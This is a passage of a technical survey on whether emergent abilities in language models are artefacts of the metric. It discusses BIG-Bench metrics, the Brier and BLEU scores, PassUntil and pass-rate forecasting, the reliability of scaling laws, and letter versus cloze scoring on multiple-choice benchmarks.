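With this formula, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The five include exact match, multiple-choice accuracy (BIG-Bench's "multiple-choice grade") and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlap with reference texts. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also checked Wei's hand-made list. All the emergent cases on that list fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the cases were under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

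### How common the two metrics are

The 92% figure means little unless we know how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall. If 92% of all its tasks used them, we would expect about 92% of the emergent tasks to use them even if the choice of metric had no effect.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) provide one base rate in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, a study of more than 56,000 BIG-Bench results. One data-cleaning step kept only results whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L-Sum, which made up 93% of the results before that step. All the other metrics shared the remaining 7%, so most of them had few chances to show a jump. The finding that at least 34 of the 39 metrics showed no jumps is therefore weak evidence. The 93% isn't directly comparable with the 92% because it covers three metrics instead of two and counts results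 instead of tasks.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) selected a clean subset of BIG-Bench for another purpose. It dropped tasks with several subtasks, fewer than 150 examples or no human baseline, among others. Of the 67 tasks left (a different 67 from the emergent ones), 57 (85%) used multiple choice or exact match. The paper names the tasks it dropped at each step, so readers can look them up in Wei and colleagues' classification.

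| Wei and colleagues' verdict | Multiple choice or exact match | Another metric |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 29 | 1 |
| Smooth improvement | 9 | 4 |
| No model better than random | 13 | 3 |
| Other or unlisted | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 57 | 10 |

In this subset, about half of the tasks with the two suspect metrics are emergent, compared with one in ten of the rest. If the metric had no connection with emergence, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in 60. So the base rate accounts for most of the 92%, but probably not all of it.

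The comparison can't show that the metric caused the jumps, because contributors choose a metric to suit the task. The ten tasks in the last column mostly ask for free text, such as answers in Hindi or database queries, and performance on them may improve differently than on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the metric. Performance also improved smoothly on nine tasks that used the two suspect metrics, so those metrics don't always produce a jump.

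### Jumps by chance

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some of the jumps may be noise. They write that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give around a million combinations, so a few will look like jumps by chance, which is the problem of multiple comparisons. But 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, and even that is too high because many metrics apply to only a few tasks.

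The argument still holds after the correction, but it probably explains only a minority of the cases. Suppose that one curve in 1,000 looks like a jump by chance. 88,000 curves would then produce 88 false alarms. But if Wei and colleagues judged each task by its main metric, they looked at no more than about 2,100 curves (210 tasks times ten model families), which would produce at most about two.

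Small tests make it more likely that an apparent jump is due to chance. At least 22 of the 67 emergent tasks have fewer than 150 examples, according to the lists in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, and one of them, on logical arguments, has only 32. Two models that both guess among four options could easily differ by 15 points on a test that short.

Whether a curve jumps can also depend on chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small networks of each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. It then applied the BIG-Bench formula to the curves. Some seeds produced a sudden jump with scale and others a nearly straight line. The runs tended to either succeed or fail, with little in between, so a curve jumped wherever it passed from a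 failed run to a successful one. Large models are too expensive to train many times, and researchers cannot tell from a curve with one run per size whether its jump would happen again in the same place.

### LaMDA's answers under the Brier score

Rescoring existing answers is a cleaner test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do it for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score.

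The sample was small. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* counts four tasks in it, and also objects that a Brier score can improve without the model learning which options are right. The survey adds that one of the four, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, had not jumped under accuracy either, which leaves three tasks for the comparison.

There is also a difficulty in the theory, because a multiple-choice threshold doesn't produce the shape of the published curves so easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes such metrics with the formula

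A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous score, τ is a threshold and A is the chance of passing it. For multiple choice, Z can be the gap between the log-probability of the right option and that of the best wrong one, and τ is zero. If the gap were the same for every question, accuracy would go from 0% to 100% at a single model size. But the published curves start at the level of guessing, where the model already gets some questions right.

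If a test has two options per question, and the gaps between a model's scores for the right and wrong options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model with an average gap of zero gets 50%. As the average rises to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, accuracy rises to 69%, 84% and 93%. The first increase is the largest, so steady progress raises accuracy from the start. Accuracy stays at 50% only while the average gap stays near zero, which means that the model doesn't yet favour the right option. A threshold hides much more progress when accuracy starts at zero, as it does under exact match.

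Wei and colleagues' appendix offers a likely explanation for why a continuous score would improve while accuracy stays at chance. On three multiple-choice tasks, they tracked the average log-probabilities LaMDA gave to the right and wrong options. Both rose with scale, because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at the same point.

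A model's continuous score can improve while it is still guessing. In an invented example, one model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99, so the right option's log-probability averages −2.31. Another model gives both options 0.5, for an average of −0.69. The second model scores much better, though it knows no more about the answer. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA may therefore partly reflect the models becoming less overconfident rather than gradually learning the answers.

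### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, which they chose because they knew of no abrupt changes with scale there.

The first vision networks in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" were autoencoders, which compress an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as that set grew. The paper then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

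They got similar results with image classifiers. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and small convolutional networks to read the handwritten digits of MNIST. In both cases, accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size, but the score rose sharply when the network had to classify every image in a group correctly to get any credit. With MNIST, the effect was strongest when they plotted only a few model sizes. The digit experiment illustrates the p^L formula more cleanly than arithmetic does, because the images in a group are independent.

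These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they don't show that this happened in BIG-Bench. In the vision experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the smooth curve first and then chose a metric that would distort it. For a published jump, only the curve with the jump may be available, and a sudden change in the models could produce a similar shape. Schaeffer and colleagues also draw a comparison with BIG-Bench's periodic table task, which is a curious choice because Wei and colleagues had classified that task as improving smoothly.

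### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The three tasks that still jump under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT come from a test of partial credit that Wei and colleagues ran before the Stanford paper appeared. For emergent tasks in which the model writes its answer, they plotted every metric that BIG-Bench offered. They left out two such tasks, unscrambling words and repeating words according to instructions, because partial credit for individual words makes little sense there.

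Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum are steep metrics themselves, which is more convincing for BLEU than for ROUGE-L-Sum. BLEU calculates what share of an answer's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference text, then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. If any share is zero, the score is zero. In their example, a model writes "hello there general", exactly as required, and gets a BLEU score of 0 because a three-word answer contains no run of four.

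For longer answers, BLEU is steeper than edit distance but less steep than exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and BLEU, their geometric mean, is about p^2.5. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, BLEU goes from 18% to 77%, while exact match on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 59%. BLEU would therefore make steady progress look somewhat sudden, but it would hide much less of the early progress than exact match does.

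The reply about ROUGE-L-Sum depends on the number of reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the metric can combine matches with several references, which gives an extra advantage to models that make few mistakes. With a single reference, there are no matches to combine, so a model that puts the right token in 90% of the places scores at least 90%, and the score can't fall much faster than accuracy per token. Their appendix has no similar argument about BLEURT, which uses a trained network to score how close two texts are.

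The kink in cross-entropy is harder to attribute to the metric. Cross-entropy is the loss on the correct answer, so it improves with any increase in that answer's probability and has no threshold. On the six tasks for which Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's cross-entropy, it improved before the ordinary scores did. On the three with written answers, the improvement also sped up at the point of emergence, producing what they call an "elbow" in the curve. The clearest case is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, in which the model turns phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Wei later described the kink there as large and hard to predict, and used it to argue that smooth improvement on some tasks does not imply smooth improvement on all. Transliteration is also the only emergent task in the right-hand column of the table above, and its usual metric is BLEU.

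The kink shows that something changed at that size, but the cause could be how Google trained the models. Google trained the LaMDA models with 8.6 and 29 billion parameters on 132 billion tokens each, and the next two larger models on 292 billion and 674 billion. The horizontal axis of Wei and colleagues' plots is training compute, which accounts for the extra text, but a change in the ratio of text to parameters could still bend the curve.

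The kink also does not show what the larger models had learned. The prompts contained two solved examples. If models above a certain size began to recognise from these that they should respell the sentence, the probability of every correct answer would rise at once, even if the models were no better at matching sounds with letters. Cross-entropy cannot distinguish learning the answer format in this way from getting better at transliteration.

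Wei and colleagues' other main objection was that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model makes one choice instead of writing a long answer that a single bad token could make wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold, but as the two-option example showed, a threshold alone does not explain why scores stay at chance and then rise. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the literature shows discontinuities even with one-step predictions and continuous metrics, so "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

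Wei also describes tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply, a pattern the metric explanation does not cover. A metric that rewards every improvement, however unevenly, can make gradual progress look sudden, but scores on it cannot fall while the models are steadily improving. Either the models got worse at first, or the metric was rewarding something other than the skill, such as a lucky guess that a slightly better model no longer makes.

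### Predicting the hard score

Wei's challenge to predict the hard score from a smooth one applies to BIG-Bench as much as to arithmetic. Wei and colleagues could not make that prediction from their own cross-entropy curves, and Wei called it an open question how precisely anyone could predict when a jump would occur.

Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's BIG-Bench score from its family, its size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. On randomly chosen results held back from training, it explained 94% of the variation in scores on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. But the training data often included the same model on the same task with a different number of examples, so the network could learn about a jump from those results and then predict it in the held-back ones. The scores are therefore weak evidence that emergent abilities are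 almost as predictable as others.

When Ye and colleagues held back all results from the largest model in a family, the network's predictions were much worse. They explained 70% of the variation for the largest GPT-3 model and only 15% for the largest PaLM model. These figures cover all tasks, not just the emergent ones. The experiment also didn't test the kind of forecast Wei asked for, because the network was trained on ordinary benchmark scores, not continuous ones.

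Schaeffer and colleagues do not attempt that kind of forecast on BIG-Bench either. They write that some abilities may really appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. They could not tell which was which for most of Wei's list, because 42 of its 67 BIG-Bench tasks first showed emergence with PaLM, a private model whose outputs they could not rescore.

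## Code generation: forecasting pass rates from small models

Wei's challenge was to predict an all-or-nothing score from a smooth one. Code generation suits this challenge because people want the all-or-nothing score and partial credit is difficult to define. A program with one wrong character may fail every test, and a correct program may share little text with the reference solution, so token edit distance is almost useless.

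The usual benchmark in this work is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a description of its purpose. The model writes the rest, and the program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Format probably matters less here than in most benchmarks, because a base model trained on a lot of code would continue a half-written function anyway. It still matters somewhat, since a missing bracket makes a program fail even if its algorithm is right.

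Each attempt passes or fails, but a model's pass rate is the probability that an attempt passes, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. With enough attempts, a researcher can measure even a tiny pass rate.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company registered before GPT-4 had finished training. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted the law

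−(mean of log pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants.

The logarithm helps because it turns the product of a program's token probabilities into a sum of token losses, which tend to fall smoothly with scale. For code, this is only approximate, because many different programs can pass the same tests. The logarithm also makes early progress visible. In the invented example below, −log(pass rate) halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

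| Relative training compute | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

The first two pass rates look like zero on an ordinary chart, but their logarithms already show the halving that leads to 56%.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the law only works for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

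This was a real forecast over a long range, but its scope was limited. The method has to exclude problems that small models never solve, which are the best candidates for a sudden jump. OpenAI also forecast the mean log pass rate for each group of problems, not the benchmark score, which was 67% for GPT-4 on HumanEval. The two measures can differ widely. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast.

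A forecaster who records only passes and failures also can't tell from a good fit what improved. Suppose the share of programs that run rises from 0.02 to 0.95, and the share of running programs that pass rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The pass rate is the product of these two shares, so their logarithms add, which removes the ambiguity about how to divide the gain. The increase in programs that run accounts for 92% of the rise in the log pass rate.

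### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made the first open attempt at a forecast like OpenAI's. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until a set number r of them have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

PU = r / K

Suppose a model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 10,000. A test with 100 attempts would record no passes 99% of the time. PassUntil with r = 2 keeps sampling until the second pass, which takes 20,000 attempts on average. If the second pass comes at attempt 16,000, the estimate is 2/16,000, or 1 in 8,000.

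Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computing time, but estimates from so few passes are noisy. With r = 1, the first pass has about a 10% chance of coming within 1,000 attempts, which would make the estimate at least ten times too high. Early passes also bias the estimate upward on average. At this pass rate, r/K averages about nine times the true value with r = 1 and twice with r = 2. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise but not this bias.

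The team also limited attempts to 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for other tasks. With 10,000 attempts, the model in the example would have a 37% chance of never passing. PassUntil would need unlimited computing to achieve the infinite resolution in the paper's title.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Each had seven sizes, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the six smaller models with

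PU = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. If the law holds, log(−log PU) plotted against log N is a straight line, which they extended to the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

They fitted the curve both to the average pass rate and to each problem separately. Separate fits can help because problems improve at different speeds. Between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on one easy HumanEval problem, but only from 0% to 0.8% on a hard one. An average over both would mostly reflect the easy problem.

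For problems with too few passes to fit a curve, the team forecast the loss on the reference solution and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier problems. The loss, a smooth score, therefore helped to predict the pass rate, but only after the team had sampled heavily to learn how the two were related.

| Task (training data) | Measured pass rate, 2.4B model | Error, fit to the average | Error, fit to each problem |
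|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.279% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.261% | −8.7% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the measured rate. The abstract gives the smallest of the four, 0.05%, and some of that accuracy must be luck. The individual HumanEval pass rates in the appendix are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests 1,600 attempts per problem. Even with that many attempts, sampling noise gives the measured rate a standard error of up to about 0.8% of its value, several times the forecast's error.

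The forecast was also a short extrapolation. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.5 times the compute, whereas GPT-4 used at least 1,000 times the compute of the largest model in its fit.

Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emojis, is a well-known example of an emergent ability. Using PassUntil, Hu and colleagues found steady progress on it at model sizes where an ordinary test shows none. However, the largest model's pass rate was only 0.26%, and a test with one attempt at each of the 41 questions would record no correct answers about 90% of the time. They therefore forecast progress only along the flat part of the curve, before the jump.

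At such low rates, lucky guesses are also a problem. The team removed nine of the original 50 films because their titles were common words, such as "It", which models of any size could produce by accident.

### Tasks that improved faster than the law

Hu and colleagues then tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning, with four solved examples in each prompt. On five tasks, the plot of log(−log PU) against log N curved downward instead of staying straight, so improvement sped up as the models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape.

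In two of the five tasks, Dates and Identity, the model recognizes a pattern from four examples and applies it. Dates requires rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and Identity requires repeating a list such as "a, b, c, d, e". Neither requires much knowledge. The main difficulty is working out the output format from the examples, so these tasks come close to measuring format acquisition directly. The result suggests that the ability to learn an unfamiliar format can improve faster than the power law predicts, although each task had only 20 test questions.

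Exact-match scoring cannot explain this acceleration. Under the p^L formula from the arithmetic case, −log(exact match) is L times the loss per token, so if that loss follows a power law, the plot is a straight line for any answer length. If the steps of a problem improve at different rates, the line bends the other way, because the easy steps soon stop mattering and the slowest one limits further progress. Hu and colleagues prove this for any number of steps.

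The paper's explanation is that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same problem. If each circuit improves by its own power law and the best one determines the result, the curve speeds up whenever a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. A curve based on two circuits matched the data better than the simple law did. But it has four adjustable constants instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models, so it was likely to match better even if the explanation is wrong. The paper acknowledges that its test of this idea is superficial.

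### Why multiple choice is harder to forecast

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time. Researchers can still track the probability of the right option, which usually rises smoothly with scale, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

The two hypothetical models below answer the question "What is 100 plus 278?" and give the right option the same probability.

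| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 278 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of 376 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of 378 (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of 478 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Choice | 378 | 376 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of 378 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.615 |

A perfect forecast of the probability of 378 would not reveal which model gets the question right. The Brier score also differs because it includes the errors on the wrong options.

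Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost in this way. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely various scores tracked training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

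The Brier result qualifies the 2023 *Mirage* paper, whose three authors also worked on this one. In that paper, the Brier score smoothed LaMDA's curves on BIG-Bench, but a smooth curve for one model family doesn't mean that scores on individual questions follow compute closely enough to be forecast.

The probabilities of right and wrong options also tended to rise together as compute increased, though for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while a wrong one's rises from 0.0005 to 0.02. The right option's log-probability has improved a great deal, but the model has switched from the right option to the wrong one.

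Learning the answer format could explain why the probabilities of the correct and wrong options rise together. A model that learns to write a number after "Answer:" will give more probability to every number in the list, including the wrong ones. If so, part of the smooth improvement in log-probability comes from learning the format, which does not help the model choose among the options. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this.

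To forecast accuracy from these probabilities, a researcher would need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The average isn't enough, because a wrong option affects accuracy only if the model gives it a higher probability than the right option on the same question. The paper leaves open whether such detailed forecasts are possible.

### How reliable forecasts are now

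Several teams have tried to forecast benchmark scores from pretraining loss, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that such forecasts assume. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

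Small changes to a test could also alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study's models but improved steadily in another's. The studies differed in several details, including the task format and the number of answer options.

The figure of 39% comes from Lourie and colleagues' classification of curve shapes, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. They counted a sudden rise as irregular even if a suitable formula might have fitted it. The figure also may not apply to code, since Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, describe none of the 46 tasks as generative.

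Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256, using models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters. That law was for pretraining loss rather than pass rates, and they warn that small errors build up over a long extrapolation.

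For code, the best recent evidence favours forecasting the pass rate directly. In the Apple study *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law to −log(accuracy) on twelve benchmarks. Their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

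Krajewski and colleagues compared direct forecasts of accuracy with the two-stage method, which first predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from compute and then converts it to accuracy. Averaged over the benchmarks, the direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points and the two-stage forecasts by 4.4 or 4.7, depending on the conversion formula. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy is best predicted through a smoother score such as log-probability. Log-probability closely matched average accuracy in models they had already tested, but errors in predicting it grew when it was converted to accuracy.

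The direct method can't predict when scores at chance will begin to rise, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to models at least 5 points above chance. The forecasts also depend on the training data. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

The forecasts are also limited in how far they can extrapolate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues applied a law like OpenAI's to GSM8K, using the Pythia family of open models, and tried to predict the performance of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. For a single attempt at each problem, the forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. A law based on the probability of the reference solutions was much more stable, and its constants barely changed when they fitted it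 to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its predictions were no better overall, and using it before training a model would require forecasting that probability first.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to start from models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by giving the model varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, and fit one law to both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the original test. In their best experiment, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced the choice of each token. From models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too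 low.

Across several model families and three benchmarks of mathematics and expert-level questions, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The most accurate version needed several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, its average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Hints may also show a model how to set out its answer, so a successful forecast does not distinguish format from skill any better than OpenAI's did.

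Another approach is to let a neural network learn the shapes of the curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because its network also uses the model's accuracy so far, it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to forecasting a model whose training has not begun.

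*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting laws on olympiad programming or graduate-level science. Most of these laws also describe base models, while people mostly use models that have been trained further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which this further training produced large differences between models with similar compute.

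Repeated sampling becomes impractical when each attempt is expensive. van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of one attempt at a cyberattack exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute at $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, getting a single pass with PassUntil would cost at least $30 million on average. Hints, such as starting the model partway through a successful attack, could make these tests cheaper, but van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried them on safety tests.

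## Multiple-choice exams: small models that do better when no letter is required

Hints can raise a small model's score above zero by making a problem easier. On multiple-choice exams, changing the format can also raise the score, without changing the question. Many small models do better in cloze format, which has no answer letters, as we would expect if they score at chance only because they can't use the letters.

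### One training run in two formats

Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was at chance on MMLU by letter, but not by cloze, early in its training. After roughly 400 billion training tokens, its letter score began to climb and overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model got 54.4% on the MMLU test questions by letter and 42.4% by cloze.

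The cloze scores show that the model was favouring right answers well before its letter scores began to rise, at around 400 billion tokens. At least part of that rise came from learning to use the letters, though the letter scores alone might suggest that the model was only then beginning to learn the exam subjects.

An earlier version, OLMo-7B, finished training without getting that far, scoring 28.3% by letter and 40.5% by cloze. The institute announced the newer model as "A 24 point improvement on MMLU", but the improvement by cloze was 1.9 points.

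The formula f·a + (1 − f)·g can be used to estimate roughly how much knowledge the letter format hid. If the accuracy a is the cloze score and the credit g for a guess is 25%, OLMo-7B's letter score of 28.3% implies that its letters reflected the option it favoured on only 21% of the questions. For the newer model, the same calculation gives 169%, which is impossible. Seeing the options side by side must have helped that model choose among them, so its cloze score is too low to use as a, and the 1.9-point gain may understate its improvement.

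### Fifteen models in both formats

Gu and colleagues also compared 15 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using five solved examples per prompt. One of their ten benchmarks was the ARC-Challenge science test, in which nearly all questions have four options. The eight weakest models scored between 24% and 28% by letter, which is about chance, and between 31% and 50% by cloze. With 1,172 questions, even the lowest of those cloze scores is about five standard errors above chance.

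Strong models, by contrast, do better when they answer by letter. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze, so it made about five times as many errors without the letters.

| Model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% | 27.2% | 46.4% |
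| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4% | 37.1% | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 79.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 93.7% | 69.0% |

Size did not determine which models could answer by letter. Falcon-7B has more than four times as many parameters as StableLM2-1.6B and scored higher than it on both tests in the cloze format, but its letter scores were close to chance.

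These models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the table is not a scaling curve. A single model family provides a better comparison with the original MMLU curves. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, scoring either the option letters or the option text.

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
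|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The letter requirement hid some of the 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but not very much. From 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the score rose by 42 points with letter scoring and 33 points with text scoring, so most of the jump can't come from learning to use letters. We can't tell from the text scores whether the 33-point rise was sudden or gradual, because the two models differ tenfold in size.

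Published scores often omit the answer format. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, while a Hugging Face leaderboard gave it 60.2%. Both described the test as ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, but Meta used letters and the leaderboard used cloze. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 11 points with letters but by less than a point on the leaderboard.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the higher score, which is a sensible way to compare finished models. On a curve over training or scale, though, the reported score switches from one format to the other partway, and a bend at that point may not reflect a change in knowledge.

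### Scoring an answer without a letter

If P(a | q) is the probability of option a after question q, the usual rules for scoring a cloze answer are:

- no adjustment: ln P(a | q)
- length normalisation: ln P(a | q) divided by the number of tokens or characters in a
- pointwise mutual information (PMI): ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)], where u is a bare "Answer:" with no question before it

Suppose a test asks "Which mammal lays eggs?" and offers "dog", "polar bear" and the correct answer, "echidna". With probabilities and token counts invented for this example, the scoring rules select three different animals.

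| | dog | polar bear | echidna | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Characters, with the space before the option | 4 | 11 | 8 | |
| Probability after the question | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | |
| Probability after a bare "Answer:" | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | |
| No adjustment | −3.51 | −4.61 | −7.60 | dog |
| Per token | −3.51 | −2.30 | −2.53 | polar bear |
| Per character | −0.88 | −0.42 | −0.95 | polar bear |
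| PMI | 0.41 | 0.69 | 3.91 | echidna |

"Echidna" is an improbable word in almost any text. But the question makes it 50 times as probable, while making "polar bear" only twice as probable and "dog" one and a half times as probable.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of model. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the 15 models averaged 33.0% with no adjustment, 44.2% with per-token scoring and 54.1% with PMI. Pythia-1B rose from 20.2%, below chance, to 40.4%. But PMI did worse than per-character scoring on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The average there was 61.2% with PMI and 74.5% with per-character scoring.

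Some gains are accidental. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters raised Pythia-1B's score from 56.6% to 61.1%, because "yes" has one more letter than "no" and so ranks higher at the same probability. Gu and colleagues use no adjustment on BoolQ.

On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424 scored between 39.9% and 42.4% under every rule, so the comparison with its letter score depends little on which rule is used.

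### From the right option to the right letter

To answer by letter, a model has to identify the right option, connect it with its label and make that label the most probable next token. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* calls the second step "symbol binding". In one of its examples, GPT-3 answered A when option A was pizza, and still answered A when the options were reordered and option A was French beans.

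The paper measures symbol binding by giving the model each question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice. A model that always picks the same option, whatever its letter, gets 100%, even if that option is wrong. A model that always answers A gets 25%, the lowest possible score. GPT-2 and a small version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. Picking letters at random would give about 36%, so these models probably tended to answer with the same letter regardless of the order.

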